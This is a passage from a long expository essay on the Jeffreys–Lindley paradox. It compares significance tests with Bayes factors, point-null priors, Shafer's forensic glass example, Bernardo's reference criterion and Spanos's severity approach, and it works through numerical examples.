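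Even small failures of these safeguards can matter in very large samples. In the experiment with 104,490,000 trials, the success rate was 0.018 percentage points above one half. A random source with a bias that small would produce the same excess, unless the experimenters regularly swapped which outcome counted as a success.

Linkage shows that the first two questions can have different answers. Two genes are either on the same chromosome or they aren't, so the hypothesis is exact. But suppose each gene has a variant that kills 10% of the seedlings carrying it, independently of the other gene. In a standard cross, where each of the four combinations starts out equally common, the proportion of cross-overs among the survivors is

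(0.9 + 0.9) / (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 49.86%

if the original parents carried the two variants together. With 830 seedlings, this shift is less than a tenth of a standard error and nobody would notice it. With a million, it is nearly three standard errors, and a geneticist who ignored survival could reject ½ even though the genes lie on different chromosomes.

### How large the mass should be

Jeffreys set c = ½ to express ignorance about whether a new parameter is needed. Lindley (2009), in *Comment*, called the concentration on the null value one of Jeffreys's triumphs but added that there is "no ignorance here". The two remarks are compatible because someone who is undecided between H0 and H1 can still hold a strong opinion about θ, with half the probability on a single value.

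Indifference also gives different answers depending on how one divides the possibilities. *Contact, conflict, or opportunity* (2026), a study of how exposure to other groups affects social ties, distinguishes zero, positive and negative effects and gives each a prior probability of ⅓. With that prior, a just significant result from the drug trial with 26,400 patients gives "no effect" a posterior probability of 90%, compared with 95% when c = ½.

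Jeffreys departed from an even split when there were several possible new effects. If the probability that m independent effects are all absent is ½, each has a prior probability of about 0.69/m of being present. To test one of them against "no effects at all", he multiplied the Bayes factor in favour of H0 by 0.7m. For one quantity out of fifteen, such as the node of Venus, this factor is about 11. The multiplication adjusts the Bayes factor for the number of possible effects, as Eddington's argument did for the p-value.

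Casella and Berger object that a prior probability of ½ for H0 is much too high in most research. They argue that scientists often run an experiment to disprove H0 and wouldn't bother if they expected to fail half the time. Casella and Berger would be surprised if most researchers gave H0 even 10%.

In particle physics, a single value can clearly deserve prior probability. Cousins reports that physicists have carried out hundreds of searches for effects beyond the Standard Model without rejecting it, and that such results are normal and publishable. One search in the 1980s looked for evidence of a new force in a rare decay of a particle called the kaon. Cousins gave the force a prior probability of about 1%, so his c, the prior probability of the null value, was about 99%. Even against the best-fitting alternative, a signal would have to be three standard errors from zero to bring that 1%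 up to 50%. An experiment that is unlikely to succeed can still be worth running if success would be important enough.

Casella and Berger also calculated the posterior probability of a null interval with a small prior probability. They took a single observation 1.96 standard errors from zero, a normal prior with a standard deviation of two standard errors, and an interval extending 0.22 standard errors to either side of zero. The posterior probability is 4.3%, close to the p-value of 5%. Berger and Delampady replied that the interval's prior probability was already 8.8%, so the data had only halved the odds. In their view, reporting the p-value alone hides how much of the conclusion comes from prior opinion, and researchers should report the Bayes factor separately.

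Like Wagenmakers and Ly's appeal to the Bayes factor, that reply doesn't help anyone who objects to the point null itself. José Bernardo argues in *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2010) that Jeffreys had to use a lump of probability because he wanted a posterior probability for an exact value. Bernardo later granted that some scientists may want to explore the consequences of a sharply concentrated prior, but said others want to test a precise value without assuming such sharp knowledge, and he developed a different method for them.

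### Belief or device

Many defenders of the point null don't claim that it is exactly true. Cornfield regarded the lump of prior probability as the limit of a small interval whose width he couldn't specify, perhaps one death a decade among everyone bitten by venomous snakes. Wagenmakers and Gronau, in Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance Part X*, argue that the point null represents a sceptic's position. To convince the sceptic, a researcher has to show that the data discredit "no effect", even if the researcher never believed it. This is a good reason to report a Bayes factor, but it doesn't tell the researcher what prior probability to give H0. In a very large sample, it also matters whether the sceptic doubts that there is any effect or only that there is one worth mentioning.

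One can even calculate the Bayes factor without a point mass. Under a result known as the Savage–Dickey density ratio, which *Contact, conflict, or opportunity* uses, one starts with the continuous prior under H1 alone and compares the density at θ0 before and after seeing the data:

BF01 = posterior density at θ0 / prior density at θ0

In the drug trial with 26,400 patients, a just significant result raises the density at zero from 0.05 to 0.95 per millimetre, which gives the Bayes factor of 19. Someone whose prior has no point mass at zero can therefore calculate this number, but can't conclude from it that "no effect" is probable. The density at the sample mean rises by a factor 6.8 times as large.

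Jeffreys also had a practical purpose for the test, which was to show whether an alternative is likely to represent future data better, not whether the null hypothesis is altogether satisfactory (1961, quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *The Hypothesis-Testing Philosophy of Harold Jeffreys Expressed As a 13-Word Slogan*). But which value predicts better depends on the prior. After a just significant result, the sample mean has the smaller expected squared error under a flat prior, but zero has the smaller expected squared error if H0 has a posterior probability of 95%.

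The choice also hardly matters for prediction in the large samples where the strong contrast appears. With 26,400 patients, predicting no change and predicting the sample mean differ by 0.12 mm, while the standard deviation among individual patients is 10 mm. Under the flat prior, the expected squared error for a new patient is 100.018 mm² if we predict no change and 100.004 mm² if we use the sample mean.

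Vardeman preferred to express scientists' reluctance to give up a theory through the loss function. In his example, the loss is k1 − k2(θ − θ0)² for rejecting H0 and k3(θ − θ0)² for accepting it, where k1, k2 and k3 are positive constants. Accepting H0 has the smaller expected loss whenever the expected value of (θ − θ0)² is less than k1/(k2 + k3), and this requires no prior mass on θ0. In the drug trial with a flat prior, that expected value is s²(1 + z²). If the threshold is 0.25 mm², the square of half a millimetre, keeping "no effect" after a just significant result has the smaller expected loss in trials of about 1,940 patients or more.

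The decision goes against the significance test, as in Lindley's example, but nobody has to believe that the effect is exactly zero. Casella and Berger said they were more comfortable with costs than with a spike of prior probability. Christian Robert and Judith Rousseau, whom Cousins quotes, wrote "Down with point masses!" for the same reason. They care about the consequences of a wrong decision rather than whether θ = θ0 holds. This approach works well for choosing a treatment or a simpler model, but it doesn't give the probability that two genes lie on different chromosomes.

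Gelman remains unconvinced by point masses. Gelman (2011) warned that starting from "a model of exactly zero effects" will produce exactly zero effects. This is too strong as a criticism of mixed priors, since Haldane's seedling data lowered the probability of the null value from 92% to 3%. Lovric notes that Gelman and Cosma Shalizi called the paradox "a problem without a solution" in 2013. But in *The marginalization or Jeffreys-Lindley paradox*, a December 2024 post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, Gelman wrote that for him it was already resolved. A co-author of Gustafson's commented there that asking whether a prior with a spike is ever a good idea is equivalent to asking whether Bayes factors are. The two questions aren't quite equivalent, because Bayes factors can also compare intervals or two continuous priors.

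According to Campbell and Gustafson, a test with a point null minimises expected loss under two conditions. Researchers must truly believe that the parameter may be exactly zero, and the prior mass used in the calculation must equal the probability they assign to that value. A researcher who uses c = ½ only by convention doesn't meet the second condition.

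## What the disagreement is taken to show

Even when a null value deserves its own prior probability, as one half does in Haldane's primrose example, a significance test and a Bayes factor can lead to opposite conclusions. Statisticians disagree about why. Some blame the fixed significance level, and others blame the diffuse prior under the alternative. Others object to using a mixed prior for testing at all, or doubt that the two methods answer the same question.

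### The fixed significance level

Lindley blamed the significance level, because 5% in a small sample today doesn't mean the same as 5% in a large sample tomorrow. The Bayes factor shows how far the threshold for z would have to rise. For a normal alternative with τ = σ, it is

BF01 = √(1 + n) × exp[−z²n / 2(1 + n)]

This equals 1, so that the data favour neither hypothesis, when

z² = [(1 + n)/n] × ln(1 + n)

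For large n, z² is therefore roughly ln n. The table gives this threshold and its p-value for the drug trial, and the corresponding threshold for the uniform alternative from −10 to +10 mm.

| Patients | z at which BF01 = 1, normal alternative | p-value at that z | z at which BF01 = 1, uniform alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.16 | 0.031 | 2.04 |
| 10,000 | 3.04 | 0.0024 | 2.96 |
| 100,000 | 3.39 | 0.0007 | 3.33 |
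| 1,000,000 | 3.72 | 0.0002 | 3.66 |

Jeffreys published such a table in 1936, and Wagenmakers and Ly reproduce it. His formula, z² = ln(2n/π), happens to match the one for the uniform alternative in the drug trial, so his entries agree with the last column up to 100,000 observations, where his table stops.

He explained the rising threshold as an allowance for selection. H0 specifies one value before the data come in, whereas H1 allows a range from which we pick the value that fits best. The 20 mm range is 20 standard errors long with 100 patients and 325 with 26,400. The larger trial has many more distinguishable values to pick from, so a good fit from one of them is less impressive.

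This is a good argument against comparing H0 with the best-fitting value, under which the data are always 6.8 times as likely as under H0 when z = 1.96. It's less convincing against the p-value as an error rate, because a 5% test rejects a true H0 in 5% of trials, however precise the trials are.

Jeffreys had a better argument against a fixed significance level, based on counting both kinds of error. Suppose 10,000 drugs are each tested on 10,000 patients, half the drugs do nothing, and the effects of the others follow the normal alternative. Rejecting H0 at z = 1.96 produces about 250 false alarms and 78 missed effects. Raising the threshold to 3.04 produces about 12 false alarms and 121 missed effects, which reduces total errors from 328 to 133.

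Jeffreys showed that rejecting H0 when BF01 falls below 1 minimises this total if the prior matches how often each effect occurs. He didn't claim that the prior does match, only that the best threshold would rise with n whether or not it did.

Neyman and Pearson's theory can accommodate a lower α in larger samples, because it lets researchers choose α. Egon Pearson's example was a true difference of 0.4, with samples of 20 and 100. If σ is 1, a 5% test detects that difference 43% of the time in the smaller sample and 98% in the larger. Lowering α to 1% in the larger sample still leaves a 92% chance of detecting it.

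Wagenmakers and Ly conclude that the paradox has a purely frequentist form, in which fixing α and then minimising the rate of missed effects leads to different decisions from minimising a weighted sum of both error rates. Lindley had used such a sum in 1953, when he was still a frequentist, to derive a threshold that rises with sample size. Jeffreys commented that the logarithm in Lindley's threshold allowed for "the cost of installing a new plant when the benefit would be small".

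Datta, Polson and colleagues (2026), in *A New Look at Bayesian Testing*, work out how quickly the threshold should rise. They minimise the probability of a wrong decision, averaged over the prior. Raising the threshold slightly prevents some false alarms, in proportion to exp(−z²/2). It also makes the test miss effects in a slightly wider band around θ0, and the prior probability of the added strip is proportional to the standard error, and so to 1/√n. At the best threshold, these two changes balance, which requires

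z² ≈ ln n − ln[2πσ²f(θ0)²] + 2 ln[c/(1 − c)]

where f is the density under H1. The first term is the same for every smooth density that is finite and positive at θ0. (For the non-local density proportional to θ², it would be 3 ln n.)

The remaining terms matter at realistic sample sizes. Making the alternative ten times as wide adds 4.6 to z². A frequentist can therefore learn from this result how fast to raise the threshold, but still needs a prior to set it for a given trial. Robert and Spanos (2019), in *Revisiting the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, disagree about most of the paradox, but neither finds a satisfactory rule for this in frequentist theory. Spanos thinks only crude rules of thumb are possible, since a test's power depends on more than the sample size.

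### Good's examples

The philosopher Deborah Mayo asked Jack Good how to convince a naive student that a given p-value is weaker evidence in a larger sample. Good answered with an example in which 51% heads in 16,700 tosses favours a fair coin over one that lands heads 57% of the time.

As the sample grows and the p-value stays the same, a narrower range of alternative probabilities of heads fits the data better than a fair coin does. If 51% of the tosses are heads, that range is from 50% to about 52%. With 100 times as many tosses and the same p-value, 50.1% are heads, and the range is from 50% to about 50.2%.

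In Good's second example, there is a fixed gap between the null value and its nearest alternative. A bag contains 1,000 balls, and the null hypothesis is that exactly 500 are white. The closest alternative is 501, so a large enough sample can give a p-value of 0.05 and still fit 500 better than any other number.

Wagenmakers and Ly use a bag of only ten balls, drawn with replacement, so the closest rival to five white balls is six. They give three results that all have a p-value of about 0.006:

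| White balls drawn | Proportion white | Five white balls compared with six |
|---|---|---|
| 120 of 200 | 60% | six favoured by 56 to 1 |
| 429 of 780 | 55% | about equal |
| 9,690 of 19,000 | 51% | five favoured by about 10¹³⁵ to 1 |

The last column is calculated from the two likelihoods, without a prior. Anyone who rejected the hypothesis of five white balls after the third result would have to accept a composition that fits that result far worse.

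Wagenmakers and Ly grant that a frequentist could avoid this by choosing a different test statistic, such as the likelihood ratio between five and six. That works for the bag, where the gap between possible values is known, but not for the drug trial, where some possible effects are always too close to zero for the trial to detect. Only a weighting of those effects can determine how much they count.

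### The diffuse alternative

Shafer, in *Lindley's Paradox*, blames the disagreement on how Bayesians interpret a diffuse prior. Such a prior under H1 gives little probability to the short interval of values that the data favour, and the Bayesian calculation counts this as strong evidence against that interval. But the prior gives equally little probability to every short interval, and a researcher may have chosen it out of ignorance. The less the researcher knows, the wider the prior, and the more it counts against whatever value the data support.

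Bartlett suggested narrowing the alternative in larger studies. Shafer would keep it wide but trust it less. He illustrates this with a problem from Lindley's own work in forensic science. A burglar breaks a window, and investigators find a glass fragment on a suspect's clothes. If the fragment came from the window, its refractive index, a measure of how strongly glass bends light, should match the window's. If it came from elsewhere, it could have any index found in glass. Lindley took the distribution for the second case from a survey of 939 pieces of window glass that British fire brigades had collected.

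In Shafer's simplified version, the window's index is exactly 1.518458. The fragment's measured index is 1.518472, with a standard error of 0.0000219, so z is 0.64. The density of this measurement if the fragment came from the window is

exp(−0.64²/2) / (0.0000219 × √(2π)) ≈ 14,850

About 3% of the surveyed glass had an index between 1.518 and 1.519. Spreading that 3% evenly over the interval gives a density of 0.03/0.001 = 30 if the fragment came from elsewhere. The Bayes factor in favour of a match is therefore about 500.

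These numbers don't produce the paradox, because a z of 0.64 is not significant. If the fragment's index were three standard errors from the window's, the p-value would be 0.003, but the Bayes factor would still favour a match by about 7 to 1. Shafer imagines an expert telling a court that the fragment matches the window only if the measurements contain an extraordinary error, but that a chance resemblance would be even more extraordinary.

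He doubts that the survey can support such testimony. Only about 28 of the 939 pieces of glass had a refractive index between 1.518 and 1.519, too few to show that indices are spread evenly within that interval. Manufacturers also control the index closely enough that large quantities of glass are practically identical, so the true distribution may have sharp peaks.

The survey may also cover the wrong kind of glass, since a fragment on someone's clothes needn't come from a window. In another survey, of 551 fragments from 100 men's suits at a dry cleaner's, more than 10% had an index between 1.518 and 1.519. Using this survey instead lowers the Bayes factor from 500 to less than 150. For a fragment three standard errors away, it would fall from 7 to about 2. But this survey is also a doubtful guide, because two of the suits contained 46% of the fragments.

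The forensic scientist I. W. Evett first tested whether the indices differed significantly, and disregarded the fragment if they did. Otherwise, he pointed out how rarely a random piece of glass would come so close. A tiny change in the measurement could therefore decide whether the survey counted fully or not at all.

Shafer wanted a more gradual method and used his theory of belief functions, in which degrees of belief in a hypothesis and its negation can add up to less than 1. To discount a piece of evidence by a rate a, one multiplies the beliefs based on it by 1 − a and leaves the rest uncommitted. Dempster's rule then combines the discounted survey with the measurement. If the distribution under H1 is very wide, the degree of belief in H0 becomes

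(1 − a)p / [a + (1 − a)p]

where p is the two-sided p-value. With no discount, this is 1 whatever the measurement, as in Bartlett's "silly answer". If p is 0.05, a discount of 1% gives a belief of 0.83 and a discount of 10% gives 0.31. The sample size doesn't appear in the formula except through p, so with any discount above zero, belief in H0 no longer tends to 1 when the p-value stays fixed. Lindley's strong contrast at the 5% level requires a discount below about 0.26%.

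Lindley replied, in a comment printed with the article, that only the relevant probability matters, not the reliability of the evidence behind it. Suppose half the balls in one urn are red, while the proportion in another is unknown but has a mean of one half. Someone who wins a prize for drawing a red ball should be indifferent between the urns. Lindley thought the probability of guilt worked similarly, and asked what Shafer's discount rate meant.

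He agreed that the unknown proportion matters if the prize is for drawing two balls of the same colour. The chance of winning is then ½ with the first urn and ½ + 2v with the second, where v is the variance of the unknown proportion. If all proportions are equally probable, the chance with the second urn is ⅔.

For one fragment, Lindley is right. Shafer notes that if we don't know where the lumps are, averaging over their possible positions gives a flat density. But clothes often carry several fragments, and then the problem resembles drawing two balls. Suppose the density near the window's index is equally likely to be 0 or 60. The average is 30, so the evidence from one matching fragment is unchanged. If two matching fragments came independently from elsewhere, their average joint density is (0² + 60²)/2 = 1,800, not 30² = 900, so the evidence for H0 is half as strong as the flat density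 suggests. A Bayesian can express Shafer's doubts without discounting, but needs a prior over possible distributions of glass rather than a single diffuse distribution.

### Bernardo's reference criterion

José Bernardo objected to the lump of prior probability on the null value and developed a test that doesn't need one, the Bayesian Reference Criterion. Sprenger (2013), in *Testing a Precise Null Hypothesis*, recommends it because he thinks neither significance tests nor standard Bayesian tests deal with the paradox satisfactorily. Scientists often use an exact hypothesis because it is simple and informative, without believing it. The criterion therefore tests whether θ0 can replace the unknown true value without making predictions much worse.

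The test starts with a single continuous prior. For each possible true value θ, the loss from using θ0 is the expected logarithm of the probability of new data under θ divided by their probability under θ0. Averaging this loss over the posterior distribution of θ gives a number d. The test rejects H0 if d exceeds a threshold d*, the amount of predictive accuracy one would give up for the simpler hypothesis.

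For n new normal observations, the loss is n(θ − θ0)²/2σ². If the original sample also had n observations and the prior is flat, the posterior average is

d = (1 + z²)/2

A result with z = 1.96 therefore gives d = 2.4 in a trial of any size. In this case, the criterion amounts to a significance test with a fixed threshold for z, so it can't produce Lindley's conflict.

Sprenger applies the criterion to the experiment on extrasensory perception, where z was 3.6 but the Bayes factor favoured chance. Bernardo calculated a d of 7.24, the natural logarithm of about 1,400 (the normal formula gives 7.0), and called the null value of one half "rather incompatible with the data". Sprenger agrees that this result justifies rejecting one half, but not that it justifies believing in extrasensory perception.

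That verdict depends on the bound d*. According to Sprenger, Bernardo's conventional choice corresponds to treating five standard errors as compelling evidence against the null. Five standard errors gives d = 13 in the normal formula, so a d of 7.24 would not lead to rejection by that standard. Robert's general objection is that the theory doesn't determine where to put the bound.

The size of the imagined replication also matters. For predicting the results of 100 new patients, d is 2.4 after a just significant trial with 100 patients, but only 0.009 after one with 26,400. The loss from using "no effect" is therefore negligible after the larger trial, in line with Vardeman's loss function. Bernardo's criterion agrees with the significance test because the new sample grows along with the old one, so even a tiny effect noticeably changes the prediction for the whole sample.

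A fixed d* also has the weakness of a fixed significance level. With d* = 5, the test rejects H0 whenever z is above 3 or below −3, so it rejects a true H0 in 0.27% of trials, whatever the sample size. Sprenger considers it an advantage that accepting H0 no longer implies believing it, but this doesn't help someone who wants to know how probable H0 is.

### Severity

Spanos defends significance tests by changing what one infers from them. He argues that a sensitive test should detect tiny effects, so there is nothing wrong with a small p-value from a large sample. The mistake, which he calls the fallacy of rejection, is to treat that p-value as evidence for a particular alternative, especially a large effect. The fallacy of acceptance is to treat a failure to find evidence against H0 as evidence for H0.

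Spanos takes the example from the statistician Mervyn Stone. A theory predicts that exactly one in five particle collisions will be of type A. Of 527,135 collisions, 106,298 are of type A, or 20.165%. This is three standard errors above the prediction, with a p-value of 0.0027. With a uniform prior from 0 to 1 under H1, the Bayes factor is about 8 in favour of the theory.

After rejecting H0, Spanos calculates the severity with which the data support each claim of the form "θ is greater than θ1". This is the probability of a smaller excess than the observed one if θ were equal to θ1:

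severity = Φ[z − (θ1 − θ0)/s]

The claim that the true rate exceeds 20% has a severity of 0.999. The severity falls to 0.90 for a rate above 20.095% and to 0.26 for a rate above 20.2%. If we require a severity of at least 0.90, the data support a rate at least 0.095 percentage points above 20%, and physicists have to judge whether a difference of that size matters.

In the drug trial, a just significant result supports an effect of more than 0.68 mm with a severity of 0.90 if there are 100 patients, but only more than 0.04 mm if there are 26,400. The severity calculation answers Lindley's complaint that 5% changes its meaning by showing how the conclusion changes with the sample size. The numbers are familiar, since the limit at a severity of 0.90 is also the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval, and the severity equals the posterior probability that θ exceeds θ1 under a flat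 prior.

Robert objects that the user has to choose both a severity threshold and the size of an important effect, and that the second choice implies a loss function that Spanos doesn't acknowledge. Choosing δ for an interval null also implies a loss function, so this problem comes from asking about important effects and isn't specific to severity. Robert also thinks the significance level in the example looks arbitrary. Spanos chose 0.003 because of the large sample, but the observed p-value is 0.0027, so a level of 0.001 would have led to the opposite decision.

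Robert also objects that "θ > θ1 is false" doesn't determine a probability without a prior, because it covers many values of θ. Spanos has a good answer to this. Any θ below θ1 makes a smaller excess more likely, so the probability calculated at θ1 is the lowest severity that any of those values would give.

Severity is less useful to the theorist who predicted exactly one in five. If the theory allows no deviation, an excess of 0.095 percentage points refutes it as surely as a larger one would. Sprenger likewise objects that confidence intervals leave out why scientists test exact hypotheses.

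### The dispute over the Bayes factor

Spanos argues that treating the Bayes factor of 8 as evidence for 20% is an instance of the fallacy of acceptance, because many other values fit the collision data better. The best-fitting value, 20.165%, has 89 times the likelihood. Robert replies that this value comes from the data and that another experiment would give a different one. The theory specified 20% in advance. A result three standard errors from the null always gives a likelihood ratio of about 90 between the best-fitting value and the null value, so the ratio adds no information to z.

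Spanos also claims that the Bayes factor does not account for the sample size, and compares the collision data with 11 type A outcomes in 53, which gives a similar Bayes factor of 7. Robert points out that the Bayes factor does depend on n. Spanos's small sample has nearly the predicted proportion, with a z of 0.14. With 19 type A outcomes in 53, z is 2.9, close to the 3 in the full data, but the Bayes factor is about 6 to 1 against the theory, whereas the full data give 8 to 1 in favour.

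Spanos also objects that Lindley's limit assumes H0 is true, since the sample mean converges to θ0 only if θ0 is the true value. But the limit describes separate experiments that yield the same z, not a single sample mean that converges, so it doesn't require that assumption.

Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, raises the separate problem that Bayes factor tests don't control the probability of missing a real effect. Suppose the drug raises blood pressure by 0.12 mm and the trial has 26,400 patients. A 5% significance test detects the effect about half the time, while a test that rejects H0 when BF01 is below 1 detects it only 12% of the time. The Bayes factor test misses the effect more often because of the same higher threshold that reduced the total number of errors in Jeffreys's calculation. Whether that threshold is worth using depends on how often the null hypothesis is true and how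 much it matters to miss an effect of that size.

Mayo also argues that Bayesians can find evidence for an exact null because they give it a high prior probability, although the Bayes factor doesn't depend on that probability.

Mayo treats a point null as only a reference point, and the usual two-sided test as a combination of two one-sided tests, one for each direction. On that reading, a significant result mainly indicates the direction of an effect, whereas the posterior probability of H0 is the probability that the parameter equals the null value.

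Wagenmakers and Ly show that a single Bayesian can give both answers. They construct three data sets with 20, 82 and 332 observations. In each, if there is an effect, it is 48 times as likely to be positive as negative. The Bayes factor for an effect against no effect falls from 2 to 1 to ½ as the sample grows. With enough observations, the same person would be confident that any effect is positive and also confident that there is none. Jeffreys accepted tail areas as the right answer to the question of direction, provided that nobody was asking whether the effect was zero.
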